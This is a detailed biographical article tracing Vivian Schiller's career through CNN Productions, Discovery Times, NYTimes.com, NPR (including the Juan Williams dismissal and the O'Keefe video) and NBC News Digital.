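# Vivian Schiller's career from CNN and NPR to Aspen Digital and the McGovern Foundation

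## Documentaries, a cable channel and NYTimes.com, 1988 to 2008

Vivian Schiller is an American media executive who has run CNN's documentary unit, a cable channel, the website of The New York Times, and NPR, the non-profit that supplies news and programmes to US public radio stations. She later held senior posts at NBC News and Twitter. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds AI and data work for public purposes, now lists her as chief executive on its *Our Team* page.

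Schiller called her path through these jobs "very random" in a 2009 Mediabistro interview, *Vivian Schiller on How Her Newspaper Background Informs Her Vision for NPR*. The table's dates up to 2008 mostly follow the résumé Mediabistro printed with the interview.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Russian tour guide and interpreter | 1985 to 1988 |
| Turner Broadcasting, from production assistant to senior vice president | 1988 to 1998 |
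| CNN Productions (head from February 2000) | 1998 to 2002 |
| Discovery Times Channel, general manager | 2002 to 2006 |
| NYTimes.com, senior vice president and general manager | May 2006 to late 2008 |
| NPR, president and chief executive | January 2009 to March 2011 |
| NBC News, chief digital officer | 2011 to about the end of 2013 |
| Twitter, head of news | January to October 2014 |
| Civil Foundation (non-profit arm of a journalism start-up), head | late 2010s |
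| Aspen Digital (technology and media programme of the Aspen Institute), executive director | January 2020 to 2026 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, chief executive | by June 2026 to the present |

### Turner Broadcasting and CNN

Schiller earned a bachelor's degree in Russian and Soviet studies at Cornell in 1983 and a master's in Russian at Middlebury College a year later, according to MediaPost's *5 Questions for's Vivian Schiller*. She then worked in the Soviet Union as a tour guide and simultaneous interpreter. She spoke to groups of 125 people and dealt with whatever went wrong on the trip, and she later told Mediabistro that she had learned many of her management skills there.

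It also got her into television. Turner Broadcasting, the Atlanta company that owned CNN and the entertainment channels TBS and TNT, hired her in 1988 to work in the Soviet Union as a production assistant and "fixer," the person who makes local arrangements for a visiting crew. She later negotiated film and television collaborations between Turner and Soviet Television, as Next TV reported in *Schiller, Cokes Koonin To Fill Key Turner Jobs*. Her credits in TCM's *Vivian Schiller* filmography begin in 1993 and include dozens of titles, mostly as producer or senior producer. Among them are *Moon Shot*, *Survivors of the Holocaust*, *Biker Women*, *Abducted by UFO's* and many wildlife films.

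Schiller's move to CNN in 1998 was partly a change of name, because Turner renamed its documentary unit, Turner Original Productions, as CNN Productions. CNN gave the unit a regular Sunday evening hour, *CNN Perspectives*. *Kaplan Takes First Steps to Revamp CNN*, in Multichannel News, attributed the new series to CNN's loss of viewers whenever there was no big news. Schiller helped develop the series and was its series executive producer, though the trade newspaper Current credited Pat Mitchell, who ran the division, as executive producer. When Mitchell left in February 2000 to lead the public broadcaster PBS, CNN promoted Schiller, then 38, to replace her.

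Mitchell had overseen two very long series, *Cold War* in 24 parts and *Millennium* in ten. Schiller told Next TV that such series had "put CNN on the map with documentaries", but that she would aim for films of an hour or a few parts that better suited a news network, such as films about the coming election campaigns.

Accounts of Schiller's CNN years often include *Cold War*, which the network first broadcast in 1998 and 1999, but she did not run it. Ted Turner, CNN's founder, conceived the series, and its Peabody Awards citation credits Jeremy Isaacs and Mitchell as executive producers. The National Security Archive's *CNN Re-Airing Groundbreaking 1998 Documentary* (2014) describes Schiller as "a producer". The archive, a research group, had reason to know her role because it supplied declassified documents for the series and she sat on its board by 2014.

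Schiller supervised *Beneath the Veil* (2001) for CNN. The reporter Saira Shah and her crew filmed life under the Taliban in Afghanistan, partly with hidden cameras, some months before the September 11 attacks. A sequel, *Unholy War*, followed Shah back during the American bombing campaign to look for three girls who had seen their mother shot. The production company Hardcash, which had its own executive producer, made both films with Channel 4 International and CNN Productions, and Cassian Harrison directed the first. The Peabody Awards honoured the films under *CNN Presents*, naming Schiller as CNN's executive producer and crediting her with helping to bring them to audiences around the world. As a network executive she backed other people's reporting, but the Overseas Press Club of America, an association of foreign correspondents, still named her as one of the individual winners of its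 award for *Best TV interpretation or documentary on international affairs*, for *Beneath the Veil*. She shared a second club prize that year, for *Best international reporting in any medium*, with the makers of two films about Sierra Leone and African migration.

### How many awards

The award totals in Schiller's official biographies have grown. NPR said in a November 2008 announcement that documentaries from her time at CNN had won two Peabodys, two duPont Awards (Columbia University's prizes for broadcast journalism) and five Emmys. MPR News carried the announcement in *The future of NPR* (2008). Aspen Digital's biography, *Vivian Schiller*, lists three Peabodys, four duPonts and "dozens of Emmys", but does not limit the count to her time at CNN.

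NPR's figures for Peabody and duPont awards match the award bodies' records. *Beneath the Veil* and *Unholy War* shared one Peabody. According to the Peabody Awards' *CNN Perspectives* entry, the other went to *Cry Freetown*, Sorious Samura's film of the rebel attack on the capital of Sierra Leone. CNN broadcast the film in the month of Schiller's promotion, which means much of the work on it was done during Mitchell's tenure. *2001 duPont-Columbia Award Winners* also lists *Cry Freetown*, and *2002 duPont-Columbia Award Winners* lists *Northern Ireland: Dying for Peace*, CNN's film about the former IRA commander Martin McGuinness.

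The larger totals are harder to match to specific programs. The third Peabody could be for *Cold War* or for *Hank Aaron: Chasing the Dream*, a 1995 TBS film in Infoplease's *1995 George Foster Peabody Awards* list, though Schiller was in charge of neither. She was one of eleven people on the *Hank Aaron* Emmy nomination, according to the Television Academy's entry for the film. A third duPont went in 2007 to *Nuclear Jihad*, about the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. TV Technology's *Columbia University honors 14 broadcasters with 2007 duPont awards* lists her Discovery Times Channel among the winners. There is no obvious candidate for the fourth duPont.

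A count of dozens of Emmys is plausible if it includes the whole Turner unit during the years when Schiller was one of its producers and managers, but doubtful otherwise. Next TV reported 41 Emmys for documentaries under Mitchell. Discovery Times received five nominations at the 26th News & Documentary Emmys and one at the 27th.

### The Discovery Times Channel

In April 2002 The New York Times Company paid Discovery Communications $100 million for half of the Discovery Civilization Channel, a digital cable channel that showed almost only repeats. The newspaper already had a production house that made documentaries for other broadcasters, and it wanted its own outlet. Michael Oreskes, the Times editor responsible for electronic news, told the Associated Press that the company now saw itself as a news and information company rather than a newspaper company (*The New York Times makes its biggest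 foray into television*, 2003). Discovery kept operating control and gained a partner with reporters all over the world. Don Baer, a Discovery executive, said that television news was in a "race to the bottom" and that Discovery wanted to try something else.

The partners hired Schiller from CNN to run the channel, overseeing its programming, management and operations, TVWeek reported. She answered to a board with members from both companies. The channel relaunched as Discovery Times on March 25, 2003, days into the Iraq war, and she repeatedly told interviewers that it was not a news network. CNN, Fox News and MSNBC already covered the day's events, and other channels covered history. Discovery Times was meant to fill the gap by explaining the background to current events.

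She had little money to do it with. In *The 'Old Grey Lady' Is Ready For Her Close-Up*, an interview aimed at documentary makers, Schiller told Barbara Rick that the channel might pay $2,000 or $3,000 for an existing film and up to $300,000 to finance a new one in full. The channel kept prices down by buying only the American rights. It held final cut, and she described its supervision of commissions as "extremely hands on".

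The opening night included *Terror's Children*, Sharmeen Obaid's film about Afghan refugees in Pakistan, and an hour on al-Qaeda. The Overseas Press Club's *2003 OPC Award Winners* lists *Terror's Children*. By that July, the channel was working on ten more original documentaries, on subjects including postwar Iraq, North Korea and school funding in California, according to TVWeek's *DISCOVERY TIMES UNVEILS PROGRAMS* (2003). *Off to War*, which followed an Arkansas National Guard unit through its deployment to Iraq, is an example of Schiller's move from single films to series. The channel broadcast three specials before ordering a ten-episode season in mid-2005, according to TVWeek's *Documentary TV* (2005).

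Discovery Times had limited reach from the start. Next TV's *Discovery Times to debut in March* reported that the channel was available in about 25 million homes shortly before the relaunch. By the day of the relaunch it was in about 29 million, compared with more than 90 million for the main Discovery Channel. To attract attention, Discovery first showed a documentary with the Times columnist Thomas Friedman on the main channel. NPR later credited Schiller with tripling the distribution of Discovery Times, but gave no starting or ending figures. Distribution measures how many homes could receive the channel and doesn't show how many people watched it.

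The channel seems to have had few viewers. Next TV's *Schiller Exits Discovery for NYTimes.com* called it "prestigious but low-rated" when the Times withdrew in 2006, using an option to sell its half back to Discovery. The newspaper was under pressure to cut costs and had decided to spend on the web instead of television. Discovery later turned the channel into the crime network Investigation Discovery. Schiller had been dividing her time between the channel and the newspaper's television and video work, and the Times now gave her the bigger job of running its website.

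### NYTimes.com

As general manager, Schiller ran the day-to-day operations of what was then the largest newspaper site on the internet. NPR's announcement listed her responsibilities as product, technology, marketing, classified advertising, strategic planning and business development. These made her the head of a business, but the list did not include editing the news or selling display advertising.

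The division between the business side and the newsroom changed while she was there. The Times was combining its print and web newsrooms and seating developers among the journalists, and she had a part in that work. The paper also opened its first Facebook and Twitter accounts in these years. In 2007 she told MediaPost that in about a year NYTimes.com had launched a travel site, a luxury property site, a small-business section, a mobile site and Times Reader, a separate product for reading the paper on a screen.

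Schiller said the site chose such projects only if the newspaper was already strong in the subject, advertisers wanted it, and no competitor already dominated the field. Celebrity gossip did not meet the first requirement. In 2009 she told Mediabistro that the habit she most wanted to take to NPR was putting a new idea on the site quickly and removing it if it failed, rather than spending months on focus groups and pilots as older media companies would.

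### The end of TimesSelect

In 2005 the Times started TimesSelect, a paywall that reserved some of the site, above all the opinion columns, for subscribers. The paper closed it in 2007, and Schiller has said more than once that she led the effort to do so.

Schiller told On the Media, in *Natural Selection*, that TimesSelect had close to 750,000 subscribers, of whom about 225,000 paid. The other 70 per cent had free access, mainly because they subscribed to the printed paper; students had gained free access that March. The number of paying subscribers had nearly stopped growing, since she had put it at over 220,000 in her MediaPost interview earlier in the year.

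Schiller's first argument for closing it was that millions of people now looked for information through Google and similar services, and people searching this way could not find articles behind the paywall or see the advertisements beside them. In the two years since the launch, the Times had become much better at labelling its articles so that search engines would rank them highly, and she attributed a 133 per cent rise in the site's audience to this work alone. The paper therefore lost more potential readers with each closed page than it had in 2005. Advertising revenue was growing quickly, while she expected subscription revenue to grow by single digits.

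The Times applied the same reasoning to its archive. It made everything published since 1987 free, along with everything from 1851 to 1922, which was out of copyright, but still charged for most articles from the years between. Schiller agreed with her interviewer that advertisements on old articles would earn more than readers' fees.

Some columnists, Friedman most loudly, had complained that the paywall cut off readers abroad. Schiller said the paper had regretted this but that "this was a business decision". Adweek's *NYTimes.com General Manager Still PO'd at Jeff Jarvis* reports that she also rejected the theory that the Times was trying to act before The Wall Street Journal, which was rumoured to be dropping its own paywall. She did not rule out charging for content online, and thought publishers of live financial data might well keep their paywalls.

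The argument's weak point is that it compared rates of growth. A slow-growing subscription business is worth giving up only while advertising keeps growing fast, and advertising falls in a recession. Free access also put print subscriptions at risk. When On the Media's host said a colleague was thinking of cancelling his because the whole paper was now free online, Schiller answered that if the Times lost a subscription, "then so be it".

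A year later, in September 2008, she was more reassuring about print when she answered readers' questions on the Times site in a series called "Talk to The Times". In a reply quoted by MPR News, she wrote that the company did not believe a strong website was bad for the newspaper. She noted that radio had not replaced newspapers and television had not replaced radio, and she saw "scant evidence" that the internet was quickly replacing any older medium, including print. Instead, she wrote, it had enlarged the paper's audience "exponentially". The historical comparison shows that an old medium can survive a new one, but not that it will keep paying for a large newsroom.

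By April 2009, when Schiller had been running NPR for three months, the economy had worsened and she was less sure of some of this. In *NPR CEO Vivan Schiller Newspapers Must Keep Content Free* (2009), she told Beet.TV that newspapers should still keep their content free, because advertising would bring in more than subscriptions and a paywall would send readers to worse journalism that was free. In the Mediabistro interview, published the same day, she said that launching TimesSelect and closing it had both been right for their time, but that she did not know what the Times should do now and that there might be "another model". She also said she had no solution for how to save newspapers.

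## Running NPR, and the two controversies that ended her tenure, 2009 to 2011

Schiller took over NPR in January 2009 without having worked in radio. NPR's main customers were local stations, whose managers held most of the seats on the board that employed her.

### How NPR is governed and paid for

Ninety holders of public radio licences founded NPR in 1970 to gather news and to produce and distribute programmes. NPR owns no stations but had 818 member stations in March 2011, according to *Public Radio and the Role of Federal Funding* (2011), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Most local public stations belong to universities, community non-profits, state agencies or school districts. Members pay annual dues, which let them vote for the station managers on NPR's board, and separate fees for the programmes they buy. In late 2011 NPR said its board had ten station managers, five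 members of the public, NPR's president and the chair of its foundation.

Federal money reaches NPR mostly through the stations. Congress funds the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit, which must distribute about 89 per cent of the money as grants, a quarter of that for radio. CPB awarded $93.1 million in radio grants in the 2010 fiscal year, more than nine-tenths of it to stations. The Government Accountability Office found that direct grants from CPB and federal agencies supplied about 1 per cent of NPR's revenue that year. Dues and programme fees supplied 37 per cent, and other grants, gifts and sponsorships 33 per cent.

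The 1 per cent figure understates how much NPR depended on federal money. Stations could spend their CPB grants on NPR programmes, and GAO could not establish how much they spent that way, partly because many kept poor records. CPB's inspector general surveyed 29 licence holders and found that 15 had no separate accounts for the grants. GAO also excluded from the figure $30.6 million that CPB paid NPR that year under a contract to upgrade the satellite system that carries public radio programmes. NPR's direct grants were small, but it still stood to lose a good deal if stations lost their federal money.

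### Why NPR hired a digital executive

NPR had grown quickly before Schiller arrived. Its audience had doubled in a decade to 26 million, and in 2003 Joan Kroc, the widow of the McDonald's founder, left it $235 million. But its expansion alarmed local stations, which depended on listeners' donations and might lose them if listeners went straight to NPR. NPR's fundraisers were approaching wealthy donors in the stations' territories, and its podcasts let people hear programmes without a local station. There was even talk of a button on NPR's website for donating to NPR directly. In March 2008 the board dismissed the chief executive, Ken Stern, according to *NPR Amps Up* (2010), a Columbia Journalism Review profile of NPR under Schiller.

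The board chose Schiller from an initial field of 150 candidates. It wanted someone who could get public radio onto phones and other new devices, and she had run the country's leading newspaper site. In NHPR's *NYTimes.Com Exec Named New NPR CEO* (2008), Howard Stevenson, the board's chairman, praised her for removing that site's paywall. He told CJR that the problem was getting NPR and the stations to cooperate instead of competing, not NPR's programmes. Schiller also emphasised the stations in her first public remarks, saying that every news organisation in the country was looking for a local strategy and that NPR's network of stations was "the Holy Grail that most media companies could only dream of."

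By the time Schiller started, the recession had cut deeply into corporate sponsorship. In December 2008 an interim chief executive cancelled two shows and laid off 64 people, 7 per cent of the staff, to deal with a projected $23 million gap. Schiller made a second round of cuts in March 2009. She showed employees the figures, asked them what to cut, and negotiated with the unions for unpaid leave, reduced benefits and a freeze on merit raises to save more jobs. Senior managers took larger cuts. Kevin Beesley, who led the journalists' union at NPR, estimated that he gave up about $8,000 in benefits, but he also said he was "blown away" by her fresh approach.

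NPR ended the 2009 fiscal year with a deficit of $10.1 million, within the board's limit of $15 million. For 2010 the board approved a deficit of $8.6 million in an operations budget of about $156 million. In its annual report for that year, NPR recorded an operating loss of $2.5 million on revenue of $185.2 million. The budget and the annual report may not cover exactly the same activities, but the finances had clearly improved. Schiller named this as the main achievement of her first year.

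### Apps, investigations and big donors

The National Press Club's *Public Broadcasting Needs to Rethink Business Model, NPR Chief Says* reports a speech Schiller gave in her first months at NPR. She promised more investigative journalism, more work with other public broadcasters, and NPR on every device its audience used. She also warned that more job cuts were likely.

NPR released an iPhone app in August 2009, and its mobile traffic rose nearly tenfold. Its iPad app came out with the device in April 2010 and had more than 764,000 downloads by the end of the year. By then NPR counted more than a million users of its mobile apps and an average of 15 million monthly visitors to its website. The combined audience of the website and its mobile version had grown 37 per cent in a year.

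NPR's weekly radio audience grew much less, from about 26.4 million people in spring 2009 to a record 26.8 million in 2010. Some of the digital work began before Schiller arrived. NPR had hired its head of digital media, Kinsey Wilson, three months earlier, and in 2007 it had won the $1.5 million grant that paid for the newsroom's digital training.

Schiller sped up decisions at NPR. *Planet Money*, a small team explaining economics through a blog, a podcast and radio reports, had started in September 2008 without a permanent budget or a clear place in the organisation. Adam Davidson, one of its founders, had spent months trying to arrange a meeting with the right people. Schiller called each department into her office in turn and settled the open questions in two hours.

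NPR also set up its first investigative unit and hired Susanne Reber from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation to lead it. NPR hired Keith Woods from the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, as vice president for diversity, a more senior post than its previous director of diversity had held. Beesley objected to the cost of both appointments. He said NPR had hired a manager for investigations but no more investigative reporters, and that it needed young journalists from diverse backgrounds more than it needed another vice president. NPR's newsroom had 334 journalists at the time. Their investigations in 2010 included the private prison industry's part in drafting Arizona's immigration law and, with the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, the Army's failure to diagnose soldiers' brain injuries. The brain injury investigation won a George Polk Award.

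Schiller tried to convince stations that digital growth would help them too. Wilson estimated that at least a quarter of NPR's mobile traffic went to stations' own audio streams, and NPR planned to podcast each station's local version of its main news shows. A project called Argo used $3 million from CPB and the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, to start news blogs at twelve stations, each on a subject such as health reform or the Northwest's environment. Some managers remained unconvinced. Ruth Seymour, who ran KCRW in Santa Monica, told CJR that she heard a lot of talk about collaboration but saw the relationship as "inherently competitive."

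Fundraising prompted the same fear. Schiller hired Ronald J. Schiller (no relation) from the University of Chicago, where his team had raised $2.5 billion in four years. He wanted to seek very large gifts for NPR and the stations together. Caryn Mathes of WAMU in Washington gave NPR a list of her prospective donors. Laura Walker of WNYC in New York liked the idea but got a promise that NPR would not raise money in her area without her agreement. Bill Kling, whose company owned Minnesota Public Radio, said he would refuse to share a $10 million donor. NPR's 2010 accounts list gifts, grants and sponsorships on one line, so they do not show how much the new approach brought in.

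### The dismissal of Juan Williams

Juan Williams joined NPR in 2000 after 23 years at The Washington Post. He hosted a talk show and then became a correspondent, while also appearing on Fox News. NPR's news managers disliked his working for both. In January 2009 he called Michelle Obama "Stokely Carmichael in a designer dress" on Fox, comparing her to the Black Power activist. Ellen Weiss, NPR's head of news, told him to ask Fox to stop identifying him with NPR on Bill O'Reilly's show. That April he moved from the staff to a contract as a news analyst, with up to four appearances a month, according to Current's *NPR’s Juan Williams fired for one too many opinionated comment* (2010).

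On 18 October 2010 O'Reilly invited Williams to discuss an argument O'Reilly had started on another programme by saying that "Muslims killed us on 9/11." Williams said he was no bigot, but that when he saw people in "Muslim garb" on a plane he got worried and nervous. He then distinguished terrorists from Muslims in general, and pointed out that nobody blamed Christians for Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber. The next day the liberal blog Think Progress circulated a clip that stopped before these qualifications. Hundreds of people called or wrote to NPR asking it to discipline or fire Williams.

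Weiss telephoned Williams on 20 October and ended his contract, which had about six months to run. Schiller had approved the decision. Williams asked to discuss it in person, but Weiss refused. Just after midnight, NPR announced that it had ended the contract because his remarks on O'Reilly's show broke its editorial standards and undermined his credibility as an analyst. NPR's ethics policy barred its journalists from expressing views elsewhere that they would not express on its own programmes.

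Schiller made matters worse that same day by telling the Atlanta Press Club that what Williams felt about Muslims was a matter for him and "his psychiatrist or his publicist", as Mediaite's *NPR CEO Says Juan Williams Should Have Kept Comments Between ‘His Psychiatrist’* reported. She apologised that afternoon for speaking hastily and for a "thoughtless remark", according to *Juan Williams* (2010), member station KNKX's copy of NPR's running coverage. In a letter to stations on 24 October, she wrote that NPR had dismissed him because his comments were the latest in a series of incidents over several years, and that it had repeatedly asked him to avoid strong personal opinions on controversial subjects. She stood by the decision but wrote that she deeply regretted how she had "handled and explained it", Newsday's *NPR chief sorry over handling of Williams firing* reported.

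Williams thought NPR had punished him for being honest and for appearing on Fox. He said his remark expressed a feeling that was natural after years of terrorist attacks, and that he had used the same interview to defend the rights of Muslims. He accused NPR of enforcing one way of thinking and noted that he had been the only black man on its air. Fox gave him a new three-year contract worth nearly $2 million. At the National Press Club (2011) the following May, he said he had never had second thoughts about the remark, and complained that NPR had fired him by phone without hearing his side.

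NPR had a stronger case for its standard than for how it handled the firing. Its executives said they had considered the whole broadcast, not just the clip, and the earlier warnings support NPR's claim that the problem was long-standing. NPR also let the correspondent Mara Liasson keep appearing on Fox because it judged that her comments there followed its rules, so working for Fox was not in itself grounds for firing. But NPR's first announcement scarcely mentioned the history, which made it easy to believe that NPR had fired Williams over one sentence. Alicia Shepard, the ombudsman who handled listeners' complaints, thought NPR could have suspended him or let his contract run out, according to Poynter's *Ombud*. She also suggested that NPR could have made him choose between the two employers.

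The board hired the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges to review the dismissal. The firm collected thousands of documents and interviewed many current and former staff and contractors. Williams declined to take part, saying he did not know whether the lawyers would "further defame" him. The board announced its conclusions on 6 January 2011, and NPR published them in full in KUNC's *Review of Juan Williams Firing Done; NPR News Exec Resigns* (2011). The board found that the dismissal complied with the contract, which either side could end on 30 days' notice for any reason, and that neither donors nor interest groups had forced it. But it criticised the speed and handling of the dismissal, and called for NPR to update its ethics code and apply it consistently to everyone. There was no written report beyond the board's statement, so outsiders could not check the findings against the evidence.

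The board expressed confidence in Schiller but voted to give her no bonus for 2010. Current's *Weiss exits NPR after board reviews newsman’s firing* (2011) reported that the board had not yet decided how much the bonus would have been. Weiss resigned the same day after 28 years at NPR. Asked whether she had left voluntarily, she said she "made a choice" and had discussed it only with Schiller. Dave Edwards, a Milwaukee station manager who now chaired the board, said the board had no part in her departure. Williams welcomed it. Ira Glass, the host of *This American Life*, called it "a damn shame" and said that one bad decision should be weighed against everything Weiss had done for public radio.

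### The hidden-camera lunch

James O'Keefe, a conservative activist, had become known for hidden-camera videos that embarrassed the community group ACORN. He later said the Williams dismissal had inspired him to target NPR. On 22 February 2011 two of his associates met Ronald J. Schiller and his deputy, Betsy Liley, for lunch in Washington. They posed as members of a Muslim organisation and offered NPR $5 million. The same invented group had approached PBS, whose fundraiser had lunch with them and came back worried. PBS ended the talks when it could not confirm who they were.

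During the lunch, Ronald J. Schiller talked about a Republican Party "hijacked" by a xenophobic group, meaning the Tea Party movement for lower taxes and smaller government. He called its supporters "seriously racist, racist people." He also said NPR would be better off in the long run without federal funding, because it would be independent and people would stop thinking the government paid for most of it.

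In early March, before the video came out, he announced that he was leaving NPR to direct the Aspen Institute's arts programme. On 7 March Vivian Schiller defended federal funding in a speech at the National Press Club, saying it was at greater risk than ever, according to the club's *NPR chief defends funding, rebuffs bias accusations*.

O'Keefe posted an edited video of about eleven and a half minutes the next day, 8 March, along with a recording of about two hours. The video contradicted the case Vivian Schiller had made to the press a day earlier. She condemned the remarks, and Ronald J. Schiller apologised for them and left at once instead of working out his notice. The board spoke with her that evening, and NPR announced her resignation on the morning of 9 March. Ronald Schiller also gave up the Aspen job the same day, telling the institute that joining would not be in its interest.

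### What the editing changed

Most people had watched only the short version. In KUNC's *Elements of NPR Gotcha Video Taken Out of Context* (2011), NPR's media correspondent, David Folkenflik, compared it with the long recording with help from outside specialists. Near the start of the short video, O'Keefe describes the invented group as wanting to spread sharia, and Ronald J. Schiller appears to laugh in response. In the long recording, he is laughing at something harmless as the guests arrive. The short version leaves out his repeated statements that donors could not influence NPR's reporting and his warning that losing federal money would be disastrous in the short term. He made his remark about the party being "hijacked" while recounting what two prominent Republicans had told him.

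An NPR reporter investigating an attack on NPR had an obvious conflict of interest, but the first people to question the editing had no reason to protect NPR. They worked at The Blaze, a news site set up by the Fox host Glenn Beck. Its editor, Scott Baker, said the full recording gave him some respect for the two fundraisers' professionalism. O'Keefe replied that all journalists edit, and that he, unlike most of them, had published the rest of the recording.

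The full recording does not clear Ronald J. Schiller. Associated Press' *Analysts NPR video edit executive misleading* reported that it was unclear whether he was still paraphrasing someone when he called the Tea Party racist. The Blaze's analysis, quoted in CJR's *O'Keefe Teaches Media a Lesson Again*, found that he signalled agreement with the two Republicans at the end, and that the context did not excuse him. The Blaze's *Blaze Scrutiny of NPR Expose Videos Draws Extensive Media Reaction* (2011) maintained that the editing deserved scrutiny and that some of what he said was still hard to defend. He did say that NPR would be better off without federal money in the long run, and he was the executive in charge of raising its private money.

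### Whether she resigned or was pushed

NPR formally stated that the board had accepted Schiller's resignation "with understanding, genuine regret, and great respect." But Folkenflik, one of NPR's own journalists, said on air at about half past nine that sources had told him she "was forced out", and NPR later changed its headline to say that the board had decided she should go (KUNC, *NPR CEO Vivian Schiller Resigns After Board Decides She Should Go*, 2011).

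Edwards told reporters that morning that Schiller had asked the directors to do whatever they thought necessary and offered to step aside if they wished, and that they decided she should. He said she was not personally responsible for every mistake, but that a chief executive answers for the whole organisation, and the two controversies had become too great a distraction for her to lead it. Schiller would not tell the Associated Press whether she had offered to quit or the board had forced her out. She said that she "did not want to leave NPR", but that staying would have made it too hard for stations to fight the threat to their funding (Nuckols, 2011, *NPR chairman says board asked CEO to step down*).

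These accounts are consistent, because she left the choice to the board and the board chose to remove her. Her resignation was voluntary only in that she did not make the directors fire her. It is harder to know how much the video alone mattered, since the directors had already punished her over Williams two months earlier. An NPR spokeswoman later said the directors knew about the misleading editing when they asked her to go, which suggests that they acted because of the damage to NPR, not because they believed the short version was accurate.

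Opinion of Schiller inside NPR was divided. Folkenflik credited her with bringing NPR through the recession, but Susan Stamberg, who had been there for nearly 40 years, said that recent managers had exposed it to "some terrible, terrible hits." Joyce Slocum, NPR's general counsel, became interim chief executive, and Schiller went to NBC News later that year.

### The vote in Congress

Schiller had hoped that her departure would ease the pressure on public radio's funding. On the day she left, Eric Cantor, the Republican majority leader in the House, said his party's concern was not with any one person at NPR. He argued that NPR had admitted it did not need public money, though Ronald J. Schiller had not said that in the full recording. Edwards answered that without federal funding many stations could go off the air, especially in small communities. Government money made up about 10 per cent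 of member stations' budgets on average, but GAO found that small stations generally depended more on CPB than large ones did.

Republicans had tried to end CPB's funding in 1995 and 2005, and in February, before the video appeared, the House passed a budget bill that would have done so. The video gave Republicans a new argument, and on 15 March, six days after the resignation, Representative Doug Lamborn introduced a narrower bill aimed at NPR. It would have ended direct federal funding of NPR and stopped stations from using federal money to buy its programmes. Station fees brought NPR much more money than direct federal funding did. The House passed the bill on 17 March by 228 votes to 192, without committee hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2011). The Senate had not acted on it by September.

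## NBC News, Twitter and the Civil Foundation, 2011 to 2019

On 2 June 2011, less than three months after Schiller resigned from NPR, NBC News announced that she would become its first chief digital officer. According to the network's release, which Adweek (2011) reprinted, she would be in charge of digital strategy for NBC News and its cable channel, MSNBC.

### A half-owned website

NBC News did not control its own website when Schiller arrived. In 1996 NBC and Microsoft had formed a joint venture that launched a cable channel and a website, both called MSNBC, and msnbc.com became NBC News's website. The partnership was meant to last 99 years, according to Digiday's *One Year Later*. Microsoft sold its share of the channel to NBC in 2005 but kept half of the site, which in April 2011 was the third-largest news site on the web, according to Nieman Lab.

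By then, neither partner liked the arrangement. Schiller later told Comcast, NBC's parent company, that NBC had a television newsroom in New York and a separate digital newsroom near Seattle, with different managers, priorities and cultures. Microsoft ran a separate advertising network for the site, which made it hard for some advertisers to run one campaign on television and online. CNNMoney's *Microsoft and NBC end 16-year MSNBC partnership* (2012) added that the shared name confused people, because the cable channel had become a liberal rival to Fox News and the website had not.

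That confusion also bothered Microsoft. Its contract required it to use only msnbc.com's news on its own sites, including the MSN portal, which sent millions of people to other sites. Bob Visse, a Microsoft manager, said in WBUR's *Microsoft, NBC Dissolve MSNBC.com Joint Venture* (2012) that users wanted several sources and points of view. The channel's politics had led some of them to think the website was slanted too.

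### The buyout

Schiller led NBC News's effort to take full ownership of msnbc.com. NBC completed the purchase of Microsoft's half on Friday 13 July 2012 and made it public by the following Monday. It renamed the site NBCNews.com at once and kept the msnbc.com address for a new site about the cable channel.

Press reports put the price of the remaining stake in the MSNBC site at about $300 million, while NBCUniversal, the Comcast subsidiary that owned NBC News, reported $195 million in its accounts. MediaPost's *NBCU Pays $195 Mil To Secure Remaining MSNBC Site Stake* gives both figures. They are compatible because the lower one excludes $100 million in cash that NBCUniversal acquired with the joint venture. Adding the cash back gives $295 million.

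Steve Capus, the president of NBC News, said he wanted "complete control and ownership of our digital future", and complained that other websites made better use of NBC's programmes than NBC did. Next TV's *NBC News Takes Back MSNBC.com From Microsoft* reported that he put Schiller in charge of a new division, NBC News Digital. Charlie Tillinghast, who had run the joint venture, was to report to her but soon left the company. Next TV's *NBC News Appoints Executive Editors for Websites* reported his departure and the appointment of separate editors for NBCNews.com, Today.com and the future msnbc.com.

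### What NBC had to rebuild

NBC now owned a website that still depended on Microsoft for offices, technology, advertising sales and much of its traffic. About 170 of the site's 300 employees worked on Microsoft's campus in the Seattle area. Microsoft agreed to let them stay while NBC looked for new offices, to keep handling advertising during a transition, and to feature NBC's top stories on its own sites for two more years.

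Schiller listed the first year's work in a memo to staff, which NewscastStudio's *NBC News Digital turns one, looks to future* (2013) reprints in full. Digital and social media staff had joined the main newsdesk, and the website's editors worked directly with the television programmes. NBC had moved off Microsoft's services and built an advertising sales team from nothing. According to the memo, the social media following of NBC News and MSNBC had grown 84 per cent in a year, and a new way to navigate between articles had raised reader engagement on Today.com by 25 per cent. Schiller also expected iVillage, a women's site that NBC had owned since 2006 and never made profitable, to turn a profit within a year.

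With the new sales team in place, Peter Naylor, NBC's head of advertising sales, told Digiday that he could now combine several of the company's brands in one deal, such as *Today* and iVillage for a lifestyle advertiser. A media buyer at Horizon Media said NBC had become more flexible. NBC also began writing sponsored articles for advertisers, and Schiller said she was "very bullish" about the approach.

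She also wanted NBC to make its own software. The network had hired an outside company to build its previous app for the *Today* show, but its own developers worked with the show's digital team to build the one it released in July 2013. Users could keep a video playing at the top of the screen while they read an article. Television still earned far more than the web, but Schiller argued that television would lose value without digital products where its audience was going.

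Only the purchase has a clear end date, July 2012, though some accounts date the whole project to the summer of 2013. A year after the purchase, Schiller's memo still listed the office move and the relaunch of both main sites as future work. The new msnbc.com opened on 29 October 2013, with original reporting and discussion groups for the channel's liberal audience, according to Adweek (2013). The Seattle staff moved into a downtown skyscraper late that year.

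NBCNews.com relaunched in February 2014, when Schiller was already at Twitter. *New NBCNews.com focuses on storytelling* (Hill, 2014) quotes Deborah Turness, who had succeeded Capus, as saying, "We got our site back!" The redesign had taken more than a year, so much of the work happened under Schiller. She had told Digiday the previous summer that her team was designing the site for phones first, and the finished site adjusted its layout to any screen. A new publishing system let journalists write a story once and send it to the website and the apps at the same time.

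### Losing Microsoft's readers

The research firm comScore ranked NBCNews.com fourth among news sites in February 2013. Next TV's *NBC's Schiller -- Audience Loyalty More Important Than High Traffic* described this as a fall from first place during the Microsoft years. But the site was already fourth in June 2012, the month before the buyout, according to an Associated Press report carried by WBUR, so the buyout may have had little to do with the drop.

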